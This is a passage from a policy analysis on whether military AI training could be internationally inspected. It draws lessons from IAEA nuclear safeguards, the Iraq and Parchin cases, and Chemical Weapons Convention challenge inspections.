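China is more willing to work through international institutions. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes barriers that obstruct other countries' AI development. The sovereignty passage is about countries that supply AI to one another and doesn't directly address inspectors, but a government that wants foreign suppliers to respect its sovereignty would probably demand the same of foreign officials at a military site.

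In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China warned of strategic miscalculation and escalating conflict, and asked major countries not to seek absolute military advantage. But it has not supported slower development. War on the Rocks notes that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

The two countries' relative positions make it hard for them to agree on a slowdown. Bessent says that the United States is ahead and must stay there, and that China is probably many years behind in chips. Under an agreed limit on training, the United States could lose its lead if China cheated, while a China that complied could be stuck in second place. Inspection would help with the American worry but not the Chinese one, because even a perfectly verified freeze would leave China behind.

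**Russia.** In December 2024, 159 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Russia maintains that existing law is adequate and that the subject should be discussed in an expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva. That group works by consensus, so Russia can block any result. Russia is unlikely to volunteer for inspections, since it opposed even a request for governments' views.

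**India.** The clearest evidence of India's position concerns autonomous weapons rather than AI training. In December 2023, India was one of four countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons. It prefers to discuss them in the Geneva group and considers a binding treaty premature. India might respond differently to a proposal to inspect training runs, but its position on weapons suggests that opposition would not be confined to the countries with the most advanced models.

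### A UN forum on military AI

The mandate of the UN's scientific panel excludes military AI, but the UN now has a place to discuss it. In the summer of 2026, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva opened a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. It is the UN's first permanent platform for these questions, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. All five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have contributed money.

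As part of the centre, UNIDIR planned to launch a forum on 22 October to bring together governments, companies, academics and others concerned with military AI. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do but more specific about related work, which includes a project on armed groups' misuse of AI and a set of "practical, voluntary guidelines" for companies that build military systems.

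The guidelines could cover training, because Geiss considers companies' design and development decisions critical to whether a military system is reliable and lawful. But a company could ignore the guidelines, and its government could forbid it to discuss classified work. UNIDIR is a research institute, and nothing in the announced plans would let the centre or the forum demand documents, enter a data centre, question staff or order a government to stop a training run.

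Russia voted against the 2024 resolution on military AI, and the United States and China did not endorse the A Coruña text, yet all three have helped fund a centre on the subject. Contributing is a small concession, though, because it commits them to nothing and gives them some influence over the discussion.

The forum might be a useful place to define terms. Governments can't negotiate inspections of "frontier training" until they agree on what the phrase covers, and technical experts from rival countries could begin that work without committing their governments to anything. To become an inspectorate, the centre would need legal powers granted by treaty, inspectors and a much larger budget.

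### Does inspection violate sovereignty?

Sovereignty, a state's right to govern itself without outside direction, is also the basis of a legal objection to inspection. The argument is that inspection violates a state's sovereignty because it intrudes on the state's control of its own defence.

International law supports the claim that a state controls its own defence. The UN Charter recognises the sovereign equality of its members and their inherent right to self-defence. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits a sovereign state's armaments unless the state has accepted the rule, "by treaty or otherwise". By the same reasoning, a government may train whatever military AI it likes, but it can limit that freedom by agreeing to a rule.

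Inspection intrudes on this control to varying degrees. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice, the first world court, held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless a rule permits it. Foreign officials who enter a military data centre, copy its logs or seal its cables are doing what normally only the host's own officials may do. But a government whose logs are inspected can still train what it wants, while an order to halt a run takes away part of that decision. The objection is therefore stronger against a body that could stop training than against one that could only observe it.

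An intrusive inspection need not violate sovereignty, because a state can consent to it. The Permanent Court addressed the general point in 1923 in its first judgment, on the steamship *Wimbledon*. Two years earlier, Germany had refused to let the ship through the Kiel Canal because it was carrying munitions to Poland, which was still formally at war with Soviet Russia. Germany argued that, as a neutral country, it had the right and the duty to keep the cargo out. But the Treaty of Versailles required it to keep the canal open to ships of every nation at peace with Germany.

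The court ruled against Germany. It accepted that a treaty restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights, but denied that signing one means giving up sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". Similarly, a government that agreed by treaty to admit AI inspectors would be using its sovereignty, and could not later cite sovereignty as an excuse for turning them away from a site the treaty covered.

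The judgment also matters to anyone drafting an AI treaty, because the court was willing to read a limit on sovereignty narrowly where the wording was in doubt, though not where it was plain. The International Court of Justice has since moved away from that approach, holding in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2009) that such limits need not automatically be read narrowly. But if a treaty covered "AI data centres" without mentioning military and intelligence sites, a host government would still use the ambiguity to argue that the parties never meant to include them.

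*Wimbledon* is an awkward precedent because Germany, as a defeated power, had little choice but to accept the Treaty of Versailles. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is now void if a state agreed to it because of an unlawful threat or use of force. The article doesn't mention economic pressure. The conference that adopted the convention condemned such pressure in a separate declaration but did not make it a ground for voiding a treaty. A country that accepted inspections to avoid losing its supply of AI chips would therefore probably be bound by its agreement.

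The reply from *Wimbledon* defeats the claim that inspection is unlawful in itself, but it gives no government a reason to agree to inspection. A state can lawfully decline any treaty, and it may refuse because it fears that inspectors would spy. That objection is more serious, and it depends on how inspections work in practice. Agreement can also fail at home. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote, so 34 senators could keep inspectors out even if the president wanted to admit them.

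### Why the Security Council could not compel its permanent members

Only the UN Security Council can impose inspections on a country that has not agreed to them. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can order measures in response to anything it declares a threat to international peace, and Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out its decisions. The Council used these powers to impose weapons inspections on Iraq in 1991. In principle, it could declare a secret AI programme a threat to peace and require the country to open its data centres.

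The UN Security Council could not force inspections on the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires nine of the Council's fifteen members to support such a decision and lets any of these five permanent members veto it. If fourteen members voted to inspect American military data centres and the United States voted against, the resolution would fail. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from some votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes, so the United States could still veto compulsory measures against itself.

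Governments cannot bypass the veto within the UN. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, could call for inspections but could not order them. Amending the Charter to remove the veto would require ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, so any of the five could block the amendment.

The UN Security Council could legally order inspections in India or the Netherlands if no permanent member vetoed them. A country with a close ally among the five permanent members could usually rely on that ally's veto. Compulsory inspection would therefore apply to states with neither a veto nor such an ally, while the United States and China, which lead in AI, would admit inspectors only by choice.

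## Nuclear safeguards and the military sites they do not reach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the most often proposed model for an AI inspectorate. It checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors have sometimes entered military sites, with the host's agreement or on the orders of the UN Security Council. But the five countries that can veto such orders are also the five recognised nuclear powers, and they decide which of their facilities the IAEA may inspect.

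### How safeguards follow nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every member except the five nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA checks, called safeguards. The standard text for safeguards agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153. It applies safeguards to all nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" in a country, solely to check that none of it goes into nuclear explosives.

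The inspectors' main method is accounting. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships out 80. Its books should show 520. If the plant measures its stock and finds 518.5, 1.5 kilograms are unaccounted for, and the inspectors ask whether measurement error could explain the gap. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so a gap of 10 kilograms would be alarming. Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

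In routine inspections, inspectors may only read the records and visit agreed "strategic points" where they can measure the material, usually with a day to a week of notice. The host country can reject individual inspectors and send its own officials to accompany the rest. If the IAEA finds a country's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection at other locations, but it needs the country's agreement to enter them. If the country refuses, the IAEA's board can demand urgent action, and can report the country to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify where the country's nuclear material is.

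In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear work. This did not legally exempt them, because North Korea's safeguards agreement covered its nuclear material wherever it was. But the inspectors could not get in without North Korea's cooperation, and within weeks it announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

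### Paragraph 14 and submarine fuel

The NPT bans nuclear explosives for most of its members but does not ban every military use of nuclear energy. A country without nuclear weapons may build a nuclear-powered submarine, and paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 explains how it can take the fuel out of safeguards.

The country first tells the IAEA about the activity. It must confirm that it has not promised to keep this material for peaceful use, as it might have done when buying it from abroad, and that it will not make explosives with the material while safeguards are suspended. It then agrees with the IAEA on when the suspension begins and ends, and keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

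When a country uses nuclear material in naval reactors, the IAEA's agreement covers only timing, procedures and reporting. It does not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity", so inspectors would know how much uranium a navy held but could not go aboard to see it in the reactor. Naval reactors can run on uranium enriched enough for a bomb, and for years the main evidence that a navy had not diverted its fuel could be its government's word. Brazil and Australia, neither of which has nuclear weapons, both plan nuclear-powered submarines and have opened talks with the IAEA on how to handle the fuel.

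### Iraq after 1991

Iraq had a safeguards agreement in the 1980s, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They missed a large secret weapons programme, part of it in other buildings on the same site. The programme became known only after Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

The Security Council then imposed the widest inspection powers any international body has held over a state's military. Resolution 687 of April 1991 tasked the IAEA with finding and dismantling Iraq's nuclear weapons work, and created a separate UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Resolution 707, passed that August after Iraq had obstructed the first visits, demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any site, record or vehicle the inspectors chose.

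Iraq still resisted the inspections. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment away from a base. In September Iraq held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to give back documents on the weapons programme. But Iraq was under sanctions that would last until it disarmed, and the countries that had defeated it kept threatening force. By the late 1990s the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq could still produce weapons material in useful amounts.

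UNSCOM depended on governments for staff, equipment and intelligence, including an American U-2 spy plane. Iraq accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying, and was partly right. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported, citing US government employees and documents, that American intelligence had used UNSCOM for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Agents had worked in UNSCOM's teams and hidden listening equipment in its monitoring systems without its knowledge. The reports concerned UNSCOM, not the IAEA.

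By then inspections had stopped. Iraq ended its cooperation in October 1998, and the inspectors left in December, shortly before American and British air strikes. No UN weapons inspectors searched Iraq again until November 2002. UNSCOM's successor hired its inspectors as UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments.

A government asked to admit AI inspectors could fairly cite the UNSCOM case. UNSCOM installed cameras and transmitters to monitor compliance, and American intelligence used them to hide its own equipment. Several AI proposals would similarly place sealed meters on the power supply and network cables of data centres for months at a time. An AI inspectorate could let the host examine every device before installation, but it would then have to check that the host had not altered the device.

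### What the Additional Protocol adds

After Iraq, governments negotiated a model agreement to help the IAEA find secret programmes as well as keep track of declared material. The IAEA's board approved this Additional Protocol in 1997, and each country decides whether to sign its own version. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (Powell, 2002), which Colin Powell submitted to the president as US secretary of state, gives the fullest account of the American version and analyses each article.

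A country that accepts the protocol also reports its uranium mining, its manufacture of enrichment equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. The IAEA can compare these reports with one another and with what it learns elsewhere. If a country reported no enrichment work but bought parts for enrichment machines, for example, the agency could ask why. It may also visit places beyond the agreed strategic points, although the protocol bars it from checking every declaration systematically.

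Article 5 of the Model Additional Protocol gives the IAEA a limited right to visit undeclared places. The agency can name any location in the country, but only to take environmental samples there. If the country is "unable" to provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means. The article has no exception for military sites, so a country without nuclear weapons can't turn inspectors away just because a site is military, but it can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets.

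### What the nuclear powers choose to open

The NPT does not oblige the five nuclear powers to accept any safeguards. According to the preamble of Britain's safeguards agreement (UK government, 2018), all treaty members have agreed to help the IAEA apply safeguards, but only those without nuclear weapons have agreed to accept them on all their peaceful nuclear activities.

The nuclear powers allow some inspections under what they call voluntary offers. Under its offer, the United States lists facilities with no direct national security significance, and the IAEA picks a few of them to inspect. President Lyndon Johnson promised this arrangement in 1967 because industrial countries feared that safeguards would raise their costs and expose their commercial secrets while American companies escaped both. Powell calls the offer critical to persuading Germany and Japan to accept the NPT.

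The United States likewise accepted the model text of the Additional Protocol but added an exclusion for any activity, location or information that it alone decides is of direct national security significance. The exclusion can cover activities even at civilian nuclear sites, and Powell writes that the IAEA "knows and accepts" that the United States will have undeclared material. The United States can also use managed access to protect national security information, which countries without nuclear weapons cannot do.

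Congress wrote these limits into law. The U.S. Code's *22 USC 8101* calls American participation "completely voluntary". The Code's *Protection of certain information* bars any Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance from appearing in a declaration or receiving IAEA inspectors, even if the department no longer uses it. Contractors have similar protection under *National security exclusion*, a Pentagon contracting rule that requires a programme manager to carry out a security assessment when a contractor says it must report an activity under the protocol.

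If the United States applied the same terms to AI, it could open OpenAI's commercial training runs to inspectors but keep them out of a classified project in the same building, and only American officials would know where the boundary between the two was.

### Who took the samples at Parchin

Parchin is a military complex near Tehran where the IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosive triggers for nuclear weapons. Iran insisted it was a conventional military site. In July 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, but it refused inspections of its military sites because it feared espionage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015). Diplomats said Iran agreed to an investigation at Parchin only on condition that Iranians took the samples.

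IAEA experts normally take samples themselves, wiping surfaces with cloths that they send to laboratories able to detect microscopic particles of uranium. At Parchin, Iranian staff did the wiping. Tero Varjoranta, the IAEA's deputy director general, said that video and still cameras had recorded the work, GPS had tracked it and the IAEA had agreed to the sampling locations. He added that the agency had let inspected countries take their own samples more than 40 times. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director general, said he knew of no other case in which the agency had let a country do this while investigating whether it had tried to make nuclear weapons.

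Accounts differ on whether any inspector was present for the sampling. *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site* (Murphy and Nasralla, 2015) cites Western diplomats who said that, under the arrangement, IAEA experts at Parchin would observe it. In The Times of Israel's *Iran*, Reza Najafi, Iran's envoy to the IAEA, denied this, saying Iran had let no inspector in to take or supervise samples. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* reports that the Iranians worked under the inspectors' direction but without inspectors physically present.

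Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, avoided saying whether inspectors were present. In remarks published by the IAEA, he said that the sampling took place "under our responsibility and monitoring", which would be true even if inspectors had only watched by camera. The diplomats were describing what was planned, not what happened, so remote supervision is the most likely explanation.

Amano visited the building on 20 September 2015. He saw signs of recent renovation but no equipment, and said that extensive work at the location since early 2012 had undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened there. In December the IAEA reported that it had no credible indications of work on a nuclear explosive device in Iran after 2009.

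The samples from Parchin contained man-made uranium particles, which the IAEA recorded in a footnote to its final assessment. FDD's *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), a memo from a Washington think tank that opposed the nuclear deal, draws attention to the footnote. US officials later told The Wall Street Journal that the particles probably came from earlier weapons work. The particles alone don't prove this, but they were still detectable after more than three years of construction work, even in an inspection conducted on Iran's terms.

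An AI site might leave no comparable residue for a laboratory to find, because the host could delete a model's weights and replace the drives. Inspectors could still follow the Parchin procedure by having the host's technicians copy training logs on camera. The recording would show that the technicians had copied the requested file, but not whether someone had edited it beforehand.

The United States would not accept the Parchin procedure on its own territory. The U.S. Code's *Application of national security exclusion to location-specific environmental sampling* requires the president to find, before any such sampling, that it is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect secret nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons, and that it would not expose anything of direct national security significance.

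### Iran and Saudi Arabia in 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran has since kept inspectors out of the damaged sites, and the IAEA has been unable to verify what happened to Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) puts the stock at about 440 kilograms (972 pounds).

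In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Since the bombing, the IAEA has inspected only one Iranian facility, the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. Iran also objected to a US reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential.

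Iran's objection goes further than the fear of espionage it expressed over Parchin. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA, reports Tehran's position that the United States can see what inspectors report and might use it to choose targets. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle prevents the inspectors from returning. Iran has an obvious interest in keeping inspectors away from its uranium, but attacks on inspected sites have made its objection harder to dismiss.

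A country with military data centres could object in the same way. Inspectors would learn which building housed the military's chips and how its power and cooling worked, which would help anyone planning to disable the data centre. Inspections would reveal little about a large data centre's location, since satellites can already find it.

The IAEA's remaining recourse is political. Its board voted in September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, as described in The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. But Russia and China can veto any measures there, and they have since joined Iran in stating that full verification depends on an end to attacks and threats, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'* from the Hezbollah-run Lebanese broadcaster Al-Manar.

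Saudi Arabia shows what a government can negotiate before inspections begin. It has signed a standard safeguards agreement but not the Additional Protocol. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report from 18 November 2026, describes an inspection text accompanying a planned nuclear cooperation deal with the United States. Inspectors could go anywhere on a declared site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there. Those notice periods match the Additional Protocol's, but the text gives inspectors no right to visit undeclared sites.

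The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the provisions "very satisfactory". He is also running for UN secretary-general, and the United States can veto his candidacy, so his praise is weak evidence that the provisions are adequate. At the time of the report, the IAEA's board had yet to approve the inspection text and US lawmakers had yet to approve the deal. Similar terms for AI would give inspectors quick access to the data centres a state had reported but no access to secret ones. Iraq's neighbours relied on inspections with the same gap before 1991.

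### What would take the place of uranium

Belfield has made one of the most detailed proposals for an "IAEA for AI". He describes four institutions that could build on one another: national rules for companies that train frontier models, an international agency to monitor compliance, an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that the agency finds compliant, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models themselves.

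Chips take the place of uranium in this plan. Belfield argues that they may be easier to control, since between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive nuclear goods that suppliers restrict, while many steps in making AI chips each involve only one to three companies. He responds to critics who object that AI is intangible software by saying that the finished model may be intangible, but training it takes tangible equipment and energy.

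That answer works for finding a large training run but less well for accounting, because chips are more like the machines that enrich uranium than like uranium itself. Uranium diverted to a secret bomb is missing from the civilian stock, but a chip used for a secret military run in March is still in its rack in April, so an inspector who counts the racks will find nothing wrong.

| What inspectors could count | How they would count it | Whether secret use would show |
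|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Weigh it and measure its composition | Yes, the diverted material is missing |
| AI chips | Check serial numbers against a register | Only if someone moves the chips |
| Training compute | Estimate it from meters and logs | Yes, if the run exceeds the measurement error |
| Model weights | No reliable method, since copying is cheap | No, because the original stays in place |

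Training compute is the closest match to nuclear material. Inspectors could work out how much computing a data centre had done in a year, subtract the jobs it had declared and investigate the difference. If 2,000 H100 chips ran all year at 40 percent of their peak rate, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the meters were accurate to within 3 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, inspectors could miss about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A secret run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would stand out because it would use 16 percent of the year's computing. Fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of secret reports would take about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the amount inspectors could miss.

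Even this calculation depends on the host's description of its declared jobs. IAEA inspectors can measure plutonium with their own instruments, regardless of what is in the plant's records. If a host said that a military cluster had spent six months running a finished model, an AI inspector would need some way to confirm it. Perhaps they could use an information barrier, which would give an agreed answer and withhold the secret data.

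Paragraph 14 would also work badly for AI. A government might withdraw 5,000 chips from inspection to run models for its navy and promise not to train a frontier model on them. Uranium fuel changes in a reactor, so inspectors who measure it on its return learn something about how the navy used it, but they could not learn this from returned chips. An AI treaty would also have to define the forbidden activity as clearly as the NPT's ban on nuclear explosives does, or nobody could tell which military uses remained lawful.

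### Which of the IAEA's tools could work for AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 tools the IAEA uses to assess a country's nuclear programme. For each tool, she asks what an AI equivalent would look like, how hard it would be to build, who would have to cooperate and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail.

She rates a public database of open-source information as highly feasible. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, tags them by country and facility, and passes them to analysts, who discard irrelevant items. A version for AI could add patents and chip shipments, and researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

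Krawec rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting as medium. Countries already give the IAEA trade data beyond what their agreements require, and AI companies already publish some safety information about their models. She suggests that the companies add incident reports and test results. She rates hardware inventories as the least feasible of the three, because an international body would need the power to demand them. Data centre operators would confidentially list their chips, servers, storage, networking and cooling equipment, much as nuclear plants list their material.

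The ratings are Krawec's own judgments, and they measure how easily someone could set up each tool rather than how much it would reveal. She describes voluntary reports and inventories with companies in mind. A defence ministry has less reason than a company to publish its test results, and its hardware list might be secret. Of the three tools, only the database could cover a military programme without the military's consent.

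Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing countries' reports with inspectors' findings and other sources. At a closed military site, the agency has only the other sources. It has worked this way in North Korea since the country expelled its inspectors in 2009, relying mainly on satellite images. In November 2026, Grossi could still report that North Korea had extended a uranium enrichment plant. Satellite images could similarly show a new data centre with unusually large cooling systems, but not whether it was training a model or serving one.

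### Whether the leading AI states would claim an exemption

The United States would probably demand a national security exclusion from any AI inspectorate. It demanded one for the Additional Protocol, even though it had led the negotiations and no inspection could have forced it to give up its nuclear weapons. China is also a recognized nuclear-weapon state under the NPT and would have little reason to accept AI inspections without a similar exclusion.

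Deciding which other countries qualified would be harder. Under the NPT, a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. AI has no equivalent of a first nuclear test, and a country can reach the frontier one year and fall behind the next. A treaty that exempted countries by name would offend those that narrowly missed out, and a treaty that used a capability threshold would encourage those countries to race to reach it.

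Many countries object that such an arrangement is unequal. India never joined the NPT, which it considers discriminatory because it lets five countries keep weapons that it denies to everyone else. Belfield accepts that his chip agreement could draw the same complaint, and expects large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent limits on their supply. The complaint might be stronger for AI. The NPT promises countries that forgo nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology, including nuclear power. A frontier model is useful to businesses and hospitals as well as armies, so a country that could not train one would give up more. Belfield answers that the agency should also spread the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy.

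Defenders of an exemption can reply that the leading states may not join without one. The NPT offers some support for this, since Germany and Japan accepted inspections partly because the United States opened its civilian plants. Powell adds that the IAEA could use American sites to develop methods for detecting secret work elsewhere. An AI body could gain similar experience by inspecting commercial data centres in the United States and China, and American and Chinese companies would bear the same burden as companies elsewhere.

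Whether an AI body could accept an exemption for military sites depends on its purpose. The NPT was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, and it could do that without inspecting the countries that already had them. An AI body with the same aim could accept the same exemption. But if its purpose were to assure the United States and China that neither was secretly training a dangerous model, the exemption would exclude the very sites each wanted to see. Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies, without China, is more likely. His allied training project would make the problem worse, because the agency's most important inspections would be of its own founders' work.

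A compromise could borrow from paragraph 14, which requires a country that withdraws submarine fuel from safeguards to report how much it has taken. The American exclusion, by contrast, lets the United States withhold a secret site without revealing that it exists. The AI equivalent of the paragraph 14 rule would be for each country to report the total number of chips it has withdrawn for military use. The United States would then have to accept for AI a kind of disclosure that its law forbids for its most sensitive nuclear sites.

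## Chemical weapons inspections on military sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 opens military bases as well as factories to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. It has no exclusion like the one the United States claims for its nuclear sites. The convention bans chemical weapons for all its members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. It has 193 members, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

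Most inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are routine inspections of declared facilities, but a member that suspects a breach can request a challenge inspection at short notice. Article IX, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, allows one anywhere on a member's territory or in any other place under its "jurisdiction or control". This includes air bases on the member's own territory and could include its air bases abroad.

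The United States proposed very intrusive chemical weapons inspections in 1984, then backed away from the proposal in 1991 as it considered what foreign inspectors might see at its own secret sites. Britain tested the idea by holding practice inspections at its own military bases. The final rules are a compromise. Inspectors can go anywhere, but the host country has several days to prepare and can hide a good deal.

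### From the request to the gate

Only a member state can request a challenge inspection. The OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation themselves, as the Director-General reminded member states in a statement from the OPCW (2025). The requesting state must name the country to be inspected, describe the site and the suspected breach, and supply the information behind the suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the Director-General must give it to that country.

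The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. This requires the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A single powerful ally therefore could not block the inspection the way a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution.

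The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team reaches its point of entry, usually an airport. The team may not include citizens of the inspected country or the accusing country. The accusing country can send an observer. The inspected country can refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal.

The host and the inspectors then settle the perimeter, the line around the area to inspect. The accuser proposes one that runs at least 10 metres outside any building and doesn't cut through a security fence. The host can propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole area the accuser requested, so the host can keep the team farther away for a time but can't exclude a building inside that area. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's line becomes final.

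The deadlines below apply to an undeclared site and come from Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, as given in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| Latest time, counted from the team's arrival in the country | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The host has the request and the location |
| 12 hours after | The host has begun recording vehicles that leave the site |
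| 24 hours after | The host has accepted the perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 hours after | The team has reached the perimeter and begun watching the exits |
| 108 hours after | The team has access to the site |
| 192 hours after | The team has left, unless the host agrees to a longer stay |

An undeclared site can stay closed for 120 hours after the host learns of the inspection. Inspectors then have 84 hours inside. At a declared chemical plant, inspectors should reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arriving in the country and enter after a briefing of at most three hours.

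While they wait, inspectors can take air, soil and wipe samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They can also check vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars.

The inspection team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its office. Its final report sets out the facts and assesses how far the host cooperated. The Executive Council then considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the cost.

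Getting the Council to act on a report is harder than getting inspectors onto the site. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the Council needs a two-thirds majority of all its members for other decisions of substance. That is 28 votes, so 14 members could block a finding against the host by not voting for it. Trapp, who advised on the negotiations, adds that the convention is vague about who decides whether a country has complied.

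### What managed access lets a host hide

Once inspectors arrive at the site, the rules of managed access determine what they can see. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may also take measures to protect national security, but it may not use any of these reasons to conceal a breach.

Suppose inspectors suspect that an air base is storing nerve agent in a hangar that also houses a secret aircraft. Before the team enters, the host can remove papers from the offices, cover the aircraft and its electronics, log off the computers and switch off instruments that display data. In exceptional cases, it can let only one inspector into a particular area.

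The host can also limit what the inspectors learn from a sample, using a simple form of information barrier. Their equipment might identify hundreds of substances, including a secret fuel or coating, but the host can restrict the result to whether the sample contains chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products.

Another technique is random selection, in which the host lets inspectors choose a set number of buildings or rooms and see inside only those. If one of 20 similar bunkers on a base contains chemical weapons, inspectors who may choose five have a 25 percent chance of opening it. If four bunkers contain weapons, the chance of opening at least one of them rises to about 72 percent. The method is therefore more likely to find a stockpile spread across a base than one hidden in a single room.

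A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the concern another way. It might lift a corner of a cover to show that the object underneath is a radar, or let an inspector look into a locked room from the doorway. If a bunker contains code machines that no foreigner may see, the host could offer wipe samples from its drains.

The host country must make an effort to satisfy the inspectors, but that effort may fall short, and the inspectors can't force entry. They can only report that the host refused access. Other governments would then have to judge whether the host was protecting an ordinary military secret or a chemical weapon.

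### Why no country has asked for one

No country is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW still prepares for one and reports to the Council on its readiness, as it did in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Experience with challenge inspections comes from exercises and discussions. *Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* records a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries considered how to inspect a large, complex facility.

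In April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

When the U.S. Senate (1997) consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required the president to seek a challenge inspection urgently after determining that a member's violation threatened US national security, with an exception for protecting intelligence sources. The United States has since accused several members of violations, including Syria and Russia, without requesting a challenge inspection.

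Governments have mostly not explained their restraint, but the rules suggest several reasons. A request must include the evidence behind it, which could expose a spy or a tapped phone line. The accused country has five days to clean up, and if inspectors then find nothing, it can claim that the OPCW has cleared it even if it is guilty. It can also respond with a request of its own.

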